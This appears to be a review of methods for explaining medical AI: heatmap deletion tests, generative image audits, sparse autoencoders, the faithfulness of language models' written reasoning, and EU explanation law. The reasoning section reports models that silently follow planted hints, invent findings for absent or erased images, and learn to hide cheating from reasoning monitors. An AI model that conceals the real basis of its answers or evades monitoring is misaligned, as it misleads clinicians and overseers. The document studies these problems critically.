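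They removed image patches in four ways. The first two replaced patches with extreme black or extreme white values that occurred in none of the test images, and the third used the darkest value in the image itself. The fourth, attention masking, left the image unchanged but stopped the transformer from using the patch in its calculations. The table gives the deletion scores for random deletion and four of the explanation methods. Lower scores are better.

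| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black masking, the best method beat random deletion by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random deletion by 0.176. Poolpol and colleagues think the black squares were so unlike real MRI that the network reacted to the squares themselves. The scores fit this explanation. A three-way classifier gives each class a probability of one third on average, so every order of deletion would score close to 0.33 if a few black squares anywhere were enough to stop the network from distinguishing the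 classes.

The rankings also changed with the mask. Gradient Attention Rollout came first with black masking, Grad-CAM came first with white and with the darkest value, and they tied with attention masking. These two were always the top two, and the gaps between them were small. The choice of mask had a larger effect on whether the test could separate good heatmaps from random ones at all.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that much of the leading methods' advantage came from explaining a particular class. Plain attention maps are the same for every diagnosis, so they can't show why the network preferred malignant to benign. For a fairer comparison, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps across the three classes. Its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the last layer's attention map, at 0.407. The researchers don't claim their way of averaging is the best.

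Even a well-designed deletion test has limits. If a network would flag a patient for either of two opacities, removing one may leave the score unchanged, so a heatmap that correctly highlighted both would look unfaithful after the first deletion. A large drop in the score also doesn't show what the network detected in the deleted region.

### Dense breasts

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, November 2026) combined several of these tests in a way that partly separates a heatmap's faults from the model's. The study tested three networks on 1,345 mammogram views in which radiologists had outlined cancers. Dense breast tissue can hide lesions because both often look white on a mammogram. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the lesion in 58% of the views of non-dense breasts, compared with 44% of those of dense breasts.

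To check whether the heatmaps were at fault, Jaheen ran a deletion test that filled the removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, which avoids the black-square problem. In 94% to 99% of views, removing the most highlighted pixels first lowered the network's score more than removing the least highlighted first. Grad-CAM missed the lesion in nearly half of all views, so most of its misses must have passed this test. The test is easy to pass, because a heatmap only has to do better than its own reverse, but the result suggests that many of the misses highlighted something the networks used.

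The other test did not use heatmaps. Jaheen filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in score with the drop after filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied on the lesion less in dense breasts than in others. Some of the heatmaps' extra misses in dense breasts were therefore probably accurate, because the networks made less use of the cancer there.

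Density may explain only part of the gap. Dense breasts in this dataset more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the heatmaps located less well than solid masses. Adjusting for such differences reduced Grad-CAM's shortfall in dense breasts from 14.1 to 7.6 hits per 100 cancers, and the shortfall was no longer significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. The images were digitised films in which a radiologist had already found a lesion, so the results don't cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

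### Auditing skin-cancer classifiers with altered images

Filling in a lesion is an intervention, in which researchers change one thing in the image and measure how the output responds. They can sometimes make such a change on a real patient. DeGrave describes a study that compared a skin-cancer classifier's outputs before and after the skin was marked with surgical ink, which showed that the classifier relied partly on the ink. This method works well when researchers already suspect a particular feature, such as the ink. Software that generates altered images can also reveal features that nobody had thought to test.

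DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such software to audit five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps. The classifiers had to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from moles and other harmless lookalikes. The researchers used 20,260 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and 889 ordinary clinical photographs.

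A separate generator was trained for each classifier and each type of image. It produced two versions of a picture, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant. Training rewarded the generator for keeping both versions realistic and close to the original, and discouraged changes that did not move the classifier's output in the intended direction. Comparing the two altered versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking artifacts of the generator for features the classifier uses.

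The researchers discarded pairs in which the classifier gave both images the same answer or the images had obvious flaws. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of the remaining images independently, in random order, without knowing which version the classifier called malignant. For each pair, they recorded which image looked more like melanoma and described in their own words how the two differed. To describe the classifier as a whole, the researchers counted how often each difference occurred and whether it appeared mostly in the malignant or the benign versions.

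Much of that description was reassuring. The most frequent difference for every classifier was how dark the lesion was, and darker lesions usually made a melanoma prediction more likely, as they do for dermatologists. Some classifiers also responded to atypical pigment networks or to a blue-white veil over the lesion, both of which dermatologists look for. ModelDerm, however, treated darker lesions as less likely to be melanoma on dermatoscope images, a type it had never trained on.

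The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion, including its hair, texture and brown spots. In one case, the smartphone app Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as malignant partly because the surrounding skin lacked prominent grooves. Several classifiers responded to how pink the picture was overall, which depends on the lighting and the camera. A heatmap would be unlikely to reveal this, because the tint covers the whole picture.

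DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about colour directly by digitally shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and running the classifiers again. Pinker images received more benign scores from the classifier DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as expected from the altered pairs. This is better evidence than a heatmap usually provides, because it tested a prediction about the classifiers that could have turned out wrong.

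Most of the other findings have no such confirmation. No existing tool could reliably add an atypical pigment network to a picture without changing anything else. The generator can also change several things at once. The malignant versions often had darker skin around the lesion, particularly for a classifier trained only on images of light skin. The classifier may give people with darker skin higher cancer scores, or it may respond to dim lighting or camera settings. Either would be worrying, but they would need different fixes, and the altered images can't show which is true.

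The counts don't measure how strongly a feature affects a classifier, either. A feature may appear often because many images contain it or because dermatologists notice it easily. A small change that greatly affects the output could go unrecorded.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models* tries to reduce the mixing by altering the attributes it finds one at a time. It covers eight prediction tasks using photographs of the retina and outer eye, and chest X-rays. A panel of experts from several disciplines examines the altered images and suggests why each attribute might matter. These suggestions are hypotheses that still need to be tested in later studies.

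*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which generates altered retinal scans, defines counterfactual images as containing changes that are "minimal, realistic and meaningful". A generator that must produce realistic images will avoid the faint specks that Wachter and colleagues warned about, even if those specks would flip the network's output. This makes the images easier for a doctor to use, but they show only how the network responds to changes that look natural.

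A network may use features that have no name in medicine. DeGrave points out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is difficult for doctors, and race from several kinds of radiological image. Measurements of the retina designed by researchers explained only part of a network's ability to tell the sexes apart, and it isn't clear that the network used them. If a classifier of skin lesions depended on something equally unfamiliar, a dermatologist comparing two versions of a picture might be unable to describe the difference.

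### Features inside the network

Another kind of intervention changes the numbers inside the network instead of the image. Reading those numbers one by one is rarely useful, because a single node may not respond to anything a person could name. Concept tests assume that each feature the user names corresponds to a direction in a layer's numbers. DeGrave decided against using a method of this kind, partly because of doubts about that assumption.

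A sparse autoencoder doesn't need names in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the numbers h in one layer as a sum of learned features:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_kd_k

Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, each a measures how strongly that pattern is present in the scan, and b is a constant. Training keeps the sum close to h and makes most of the a's zero, so only a few features describe any one scan. A developer names each feature after looking at the scans where it is strongest.

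That name is only a guess until the developer tests it. Suppose a feature in a pneumonia network is strongest on X-rays with a scanner marker. If the network scores patients as the invented model does, setting the feature to zero should lower the man's score from 0.9 to 0.3. Adding it to the X-ray of a patient who walked to the radiology department should raise her score by 0.6. Setting it to zero on X-rays that never had a marker should make no difference. If all three predictions held, the developer would have much stronger evidence for the name than if the feature had only appeared on the right scans.

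Suppose the man's score falls only to 0.7. The feature then accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 that the marker contributes, or a third of the effect. The rest must pass through other features or through the part of h that the sum fails to reproduce. The feature's name would be correct, but a developer who relied on it alone might remove the feature and wrongly announce that the network no longer used the marker.

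Setting a feature to zero can also give the layer a combination of numbers that no real scan would produce. The output may then reflect that unusual combination, much as Poolpol and colleagues' network reacted to black squares. Replacing the feature's value with one from a similar patient's scan, rather than with zero, makes this less likely.

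## Are a language model's written reasons the basis of its diagnosis?

A heatmap marks part of an image but doesn't identify what the network found there. A language model, which generates text a word or part of a word at a time, gives its reasons in ordinary sentences. If asked about the man's X-ray, it might write that he probably has pneumonia because he has a fever and an opacity in the right lower lung. The fever and the opacity may have had little to do with how the model reached that diagnosis, even though its explanation reads like a radiologist's report.

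This question matters more now that language models diagnose well. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a test of MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that coordinates language models, on real case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

### Reasons that can affect the answer

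A language model calculates each new word from all the text before it, including its own output. If it writes its reasons before its answer, those reasons, called a chain of thought, are part of the input to the answer. A heatmap can't affect a diagnosis in this way, because the software draws it after the network has produced its score.

But the patient's notes and scan are still in the input, so the model can calculate the answer directly from them. Suppose the man's notes contain an old entry that reads "known pneumonia". The model could take its diagnosis from that entry and write only about the opacity and the fever. Every sentence of its reasoning would be true, but the reasoning would leave out the entry that decided the answer. If the model writes its reasons after the answer, they can't have contributed to it.

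Many recent models generate a long reasoning trace and then a shorter response for the user. The companies behind the leading models withhold the full trace, so a doctor usually reads only the response.

Researchers can't directly observe whether a language model based its diagnosis on its written reasons. They test this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasons mention it, by changing a detail about the patient, or by altering the written reasons to see whether the diagnosis changes.

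### Hints that the reasons leave out

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was one of the first studies of this problem. According to *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025), one of its tasks asked models to choose between two people on deliberately ambiguous evidence. The models' explanations cited the evidence but left out the influence of social bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) then tested newer models trained to reason at length. The rate at which these models mentioned a hint that had influenced them was often below 20%, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026).

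In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version of the test on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B". ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. The models' accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases, but followed it about as often as the others did.

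It might be reasonable for a model to rely on such a hint when there is no reason to doubt the user. That would excuse the wrong answer, but an explanation that attributes the answer to the patient's symptoms would still be inaccurate.

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of sentence: a bare assertion of the wrong answer and an invented clinical claim that supported it. They used 8,627 medical questions to measure how often each sentence steered the model, and a subset of 1,153 to measure how often the response failed to mention the sentence. They also compared the response with the full trace.

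| Model | Chose the wrong answer: invented claim | Chose the wrong answer: bare assertion | Response omits the invented claim | Response omits the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The assertion influenced every model more than the invented claim did, but the responses mentioned it less. The two models that expose their reasoning traces mentioned the added sentence there in 81% to 98% of cases, much more often than in their responses. The models therefore often leave the sentence out of the response a doctor reads, even when they mentioned it in their reasoning.

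In a hospital, the misleading sentence is more likely to be a mistake than a trick. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that staff can copy a diagnostic error from one note to the next until it reads as confirmed history, much like the man's "known pneumonia". The effect of an assertion also depends on who seems to make it. GPT-5.4 chose the asserted answer 71 percentage points more often when the assertion seemed to come from an authority than when there was no assertion, but only 4 points more often when it seemed to come from the patient.

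A hint can also influence the answer through a trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B had reached the wrong answer this way. They cut each trace at various points, placed the first part after a copy of the question without the hint, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the reasoning. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of one half about 35% of the way through the trace with invented claims, and about 72% with bare assertions. They had no ordinary traces for comparison, so the later rise may only reflect that reasoning usually settles on an answer near its end. The reasoning did help to produce the answer, but a doctor who read all of it would not have learned that the error came from a hint.

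### Changing a detail about the patient

Hints test for an influence that researchers have planted. Matton and colleagues instead looked for influences already present in the question. They took 30 exam questions about hypothetical patients, removed one detail at a time, and ran each version 50 times. The effect of a detail C on a question x is

effect of C = D_KL( P(answer | x without C) ‖ P(answer | x) )

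where P is how often the model gives each answer and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero if removing the detail changes nothing. If the model splits 90–10 between two answers with the detail and 60–40 without it, the effect is about 0.31.

They then measured how often the model's explanations cited each detail as an influence. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the effects, so a model scores close to 1 if its explanations mostly cite the details that matter most. All three models scored well below 1, with GPT-3.5 at 0.50, GPT-4o at 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.30. The ranking of the models means little because the test used only 30 questions and the uncertainty ranges are wide (Claude's is 0.01 to 0.59).

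One question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, is severely underweight and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect of any detail on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs (effect 0.07) and nearly always her refusal of treatment (effect 0.10). A doctor who relied on these explanations to learn what would change the recommendation would have been misled.

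Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the phrases that models had quoted from the question as reasons, and only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. This is limited evidence that the models weren't using those phrases, because an exam question usually contains several signs of the same disease, and a model could use all of them without needing any one. They also conclude that removing a quoted reason helped more often than it hurt, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. There were many more right answers than wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

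Some models do not respond to a changed detail in a question. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven open models by changing patients' ages or sexes, reversing the severity of a condition, or negating a finding. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. In one question about preventing acute mountain sickness, the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

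The unchanged answers are mostly harmless, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the altered questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Leaving out a detail can also be harmless, because a doctor wouldn't mention a patient's age if it made no difference. The mountain sickness case is more worrying because the reasoning described a different question from the one asked.

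### Altering the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning but not the question. They cut the reasoning in half, deleted or reordered steps, replaced a decisive word or inserted filler, then had the model continue from the altered version. Across 14 models the median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of them it was no more than 1.6 points. Nine of the models were typically about as accurate without any reasoning.

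Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. They note that this is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, since decorative reasoning may still correctly describe what did drive the answer. Their result is limited because an average can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions, and because the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

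Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, got nearly the opposite result. They tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two medical models that answer questions about scans. They changed one clinical detail in each model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. When the model continued from the altered text, its answer changed to the implied one in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. When the prompt presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%. How much a model appears to rely on its written reasons therefore depends partly on how researchers insert the text.

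The two studies altered the model's reasoning in different ways. If a question asks whether there is a mass and the altered reasoning states that there is none, the model can answer "no" by doing little more than copying. Deleting one step from a discussion of four drugs still leaves the model many other ways to reach the correct drug. The experiment by Bhowal and colleagues is good evidence that a stated finding often determines the answer, but it doesn't establish that the finding came from the scan.

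Such tests can also penalise a model for correcting errors in its reasoning. Suppose someone changes "right lung" to "left lung" in a model's reasoning, and the model checks the scan and still answers correctly. The test would count the reasoning as disconnected from the answer, but a hospital would prefer this model to one that repeated the error.

### Describing scans that are not there

A written finding that determines the answer is useful to a doctor only if it comes from the patient's scan. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without providing any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose nonexistent medical images, 200 times for each of five image types.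 It reported diseases much more often than normal results, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could describe a mole and diagnose skin cancer.

The invented descriptions looked no different from real ones, and the answers were often right. Across six sets of test questions, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions of the same kind, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10%. It had learned patterns in how people write such questions. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used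 the scan.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this proves a model ignores a scan when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested that by swapping a patient's X-ray for one that should have reversed the answer. Four systems did use the image, but they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged after the swap, when those answers were wrong. Another model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Text can also override a scan. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found that irrelevant reports from a patient's history strongly influenced models' decisions.

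The most precise test removes only the signs of disease from the image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues used software to paint over 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with plausible surrounding tissue. For comparison, they painted over a patch of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. Nine commercial models detected 83% to 89% of the lesions in the original images, and still reported the lesion in 41% to 62% of cases after it was erased. In images that had never contained a lesion, the models reported one 9% to 31% of the time.

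Some erasures may have left traces of the disease, so specialists checked a sample of 36 and accepted 20 as complete. The models still reported a lesion in 43% of those. Newer models make this error too. On a further set of images, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reported erased lesions 32% to 42% of the time. However, no model reported a lesion when the image was a uniform grey.

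Gurram and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers, not written reasons. But if a model reports a polyp that has been erased from the image, any description of that polyp must be based on something else. Training on erased images helped only partly. Their small model, MedScope-4B, reported just 9.6% of erased lesions, but it did no better than its untrained version on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, where each pair had one image with a polyp and one without.

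### Putting another model's attribution into words

Hospitals can also use a language model to describe a diagnosis that a different model has made. The description then plays no part in the diagnosis, and errors can enter both when software calculates the attribution and when the language model describes it. Kamalov's dementia study measured both kinds of error. Some of its attributions assigned importance to tests whose results the diagnostic model did not have. Four language models turned the study's attributions into 51,200 short reports for memory clinics.

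When the prompt didn't list the missing tests, the answers of three open models mentioned a missing test only 48% of the time. Listing them raised this to 88%, but it also introduced a new error. The smaller models' answers sometimes described a test as missing when none was.

Kamalov also checked the reports' claims about whether ordering a missing test would change the prediction, by restoring the hidden result and rerunning the prediction. With ordinary prompts, the open models' claims were right only 27% to 41% of the time. Software that compared each claim with the model's actual behaviour and sent errors back for revision raised this to 69%, and to 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The software did not improve the open models' descriptions of whether a feature had raised or lowered the risk, because it missed most of those errors. About one in eight claims about direction contradicted the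 attribution.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no mistakes of that kind, but accurately describing a misleading attribution still misleads the reader. Some reports advised that an amyloid scan was unlikely to matter because its contribution was small, but that contribution came from the filler value used in place of the scan. A doctor who followed the advice might not order a scan that would have changed the prognosis.

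### When written reasons are useful

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) found that the faithfulness of a model's explanations varied with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. One likely reason is that only some tasks require written reasoning. A model that can answer an exam question immediately does not need to use the reasoning it writes. If a model gets a drug dose right only when it first writes out the patient's kidney function and adjusted weight, however, it probably uses those numbers to calculate the dose. A developer can confirm this by altering one of them and checking that the dose changes as it should. Reasoning that passes this test is much better evidence of the basis of an answer than a rationale the model adds afterwards.

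A reasoning trace can also reveal that something improper influenced an answer, even if it doesn't fully describe the influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model read each text and look for signs that something other than clinical evidence had steered the answer. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 46% of gpt-oss-120b's steered answers from the reasoning trace, and 78% after the researchers described what to look for. From responses alone, it never caught more than 32%. The 78% is probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote their description using the same data. Even so, a hospital loses a useful safeguard when a company withholds the trace.

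Training can make checking a model's written reasoning a weaker safeguard. Baker and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that penalising a model for writing about its cheating can teach it to hide the cheating rather than stop.

Written reasons also make claims that a doctor can check, which is useful even if the reasons aren't faithful. She can check a stated temperature of 39°C against the man's chart, and a described opacity in the right lower lung against the X-ray. A false claim is a reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the model used it. True claims are less reassuring, because they may leave out the old entry that determined the diagnosis. She can't find that omission by rereading the text, but if she suspects the entry, she can delete "known pneumonia" from a copy of the notes and run the model again.

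## What the law requires to be explained about a clinical decision

If the man whose notes contain the old entry "known pneumonia" never had the disease, he can ask the hospital to correct the entry, but he probably won't unless somebody tells him that it affected his diagnosis. The simplest argument for a legal right to reasons is that people who know what information led to a decision can check it for errors and, if they know how the organisation used it, argue that it should have counted for less.

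The argument is stronger for some clinical decisions than for others. A rejected loan applicant can't take a test to prove she would have repaid the loan, so she can only challenge the lender's reasons. A patient who doubts a lung diagnosis can often have another scan or see another doctor, and she will learn more about her lungs from either than from the model's reasons. A patient who is refused a dialysis machine is more like the loan applicant, because no further test of his kidneys will show whether the hospital applied its rule fairly.

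Laws differ on who must give an explanation, to whom, and whether it must cover the model, its output or the doctor's decision. In many of them, the requirement also depends on how much of the decision a person made.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The best-known rules are in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

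Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must give this information to the person who asks for it.

The rules are stricter for health data, which includes almost everything a diagnostic network reads. A solely automated decision may not rely on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A European hospital that let software diagnose patients by itself would therefore need one of these grounds before it considered how to explain the diagnoses.

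For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of its introduction, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no duty on its own. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi distinguished explanations of system functionality, which cover a system's general logic and intended consequences, from explanations of specific decisions, which cover the reasons for one person's result, such as the weight given to each feature. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only general information about the system.

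On that reading, a hospital could tell the man that its software looks for patterns associated with pneumonia, and say nothing about his own X-ray. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Their reading seems better, because a general description of the software would not have helped the man find the mistake in his notes.

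### The procedure "actually applied"

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the dispute in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what information Dun & Bradstreet had to provide.

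The CJEU answered that a controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, points out that the court also rejected a detailed description of every step of the calculation. The information must be concise and concern the individual case. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does.

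For diagnostic software, the words "actually applied" seem to exclude a medically sensible rationale that played no part in the output, such as an explanation of the man's flag that mentions only the opacity. In the terms used earlier, the controller has to give a faithful explanation of the output, not a justification for it.

Under the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases. A hospital that bought its software from a private company therefore couldn't refuse an explanation just by saying that the design was confidential. The summary of subjects at the head of the judgment also includes verifying the accuracy of the information provided.

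The phone operator refused the contract, but the duty fell on Dun & Bradstreet, which had calculated the score. An earlier judgment on what counts as a decision made this possible.

### When a doctor relies on a score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. In December 2023 the CJEU held that such a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the court, a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no way to get an explanation of the score, because the bank could not explain it and the agency could say it had made no decision.

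Noë, Bouhouita-Guermech and Zawati (2025), in *The Right to Explanation in AI*, summarise the test as whether the automated output "influences the decision of a third party". This is too broad, because almost every blood test influences a doctor's decision, whereas the court required strong reliance. Even the Advocate General, whose non-binding opinion they quote, described a score that in practice determined the lender's decision "to such a considerable extent" that it carried through to the outcome.

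A pneumonia score could easily meet part of this test, because the GDPR's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's health, and starting or withholding treatment can affect a patient significantly. The harder issue is whether the doctor's review is real. EU guidelines that Noë and colleagues quote require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A doctor who examines the man, reads his X-ray and then looks at the score is probably making the decision herself, but if she signs a list of flags at the end of a shift, the decision may well rest on the score alone.

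Counting how often doctors agree with the software would not settle the issue. Suppose the model and an unaided doctor are each right about 90% of patients, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Agreement on 82% of patients is therefore not evidence that the doctors relied on the score. Agreement on 98% would suggest that they were deferring to it in many cases, though they could also be making the same mistakes as the model independently. Cases where the model was wrong are more informative. The radiologists in the lung lesion experiment often overruled a wrong score, which suggests a real review, but the 220 physicians advised by a fictional AI usually gave a wrong diagnosis when the AI did. The same software could thus produce a "decision" in one hospital and not in another.

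Patients whom the software does not flag may have a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR than those it flags. If a hospital sends only flagged X-rays for urgent reading, a doctor reviews the flagged patients, but possibly nobody reviews the choice to make the others wait. In the MASAI trial, at least one person read every mammogram, but the software's risk score determined whether a second person did. It is debatable whether having one reader instead of two affects a woman as significantly as the GDPR requires.

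A court would also have reasons to hesitate before extending SCHUFA to hospitals. A hospital usually controls both the software and the treatment, so a patient already knows whom to ask, unlike the applicant who had to deal with both a bank and a credit agency. The consequences would also be large. If the score were a solely automated decision, the hospital would have to explain it and would also need the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law before using the software in that way.

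Even when a doctor made the decision, the GDPR lets a patient obtain a copy of her personal data, which should include a score recorded in her file, and have mistakes in it corrected. A copy could help the man find the false entry in his notes, although it wouldn't show that the model had relied on that entry.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed text states when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

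Member states resisted the change too. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged. The Council of the EU's later draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the words "right not to be subject to a decision". It also keeps the right to contest a decision and the special limit on health data.

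A less noticed change, to requests for information under Article 15, could matter more to patients. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse a request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A hospital might have tried to use this against a patient who wanted an explanation of the software's output for a negligence claim. The May draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention. But its introduction includes an intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example, and lawyers could still argue about that wording.

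None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament adopts its own position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Parliament should do so in February, according to Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The existing Article 22 remains in force until the two sides agree on a final text.

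### The AI Act and most diagnostic devices

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation, in Article 86, which applies even if the decision is not solely automated. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer, the organisation using an AI system, takes "on the basis of the output". If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

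This requirement comes closer than the GDPR's to an explanation of the clinical decision. A hospital might have to say that a score moved a patient down the queue and that a nurse confirmed the new position after checking his temperature, but it might not have to say how the network calculated the score.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic software is high-risk under Annex I instead. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Annex I covers products already subject to certain EU safety laws, including medical devices. Software in this group is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. A network that flags pneumonia on X-rays would therefore normally be subject to the Act's strict rules for high-risk systems, but Article 86 would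 not give the patient a right to an explanation of a decision based on it.

Annex III does include some healthcare uses, such as systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services, including healthcare. The second category might cover a public programme for allocating dialysis, depending on how it worked. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* gives another example, a mental health application that reads facial expressions.

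Emergency triage is complicated because the software may also be a medical device. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat triage software as high-risk under the device route if it meets that route's conditions. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks both routes can apply to the same product. On the plain wording of Article 86, triage software is still "listed in Annex III" even if it is also a device, so the patient should keep the right to an explanation. A manufacturer could argue otherwise, and final guidelines would help clarify this.

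In July 2026 an amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 86, which is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But Article 86 depends on those rules to classify systems as high-risk, so a patient will probably struggle to use it before December 2027.

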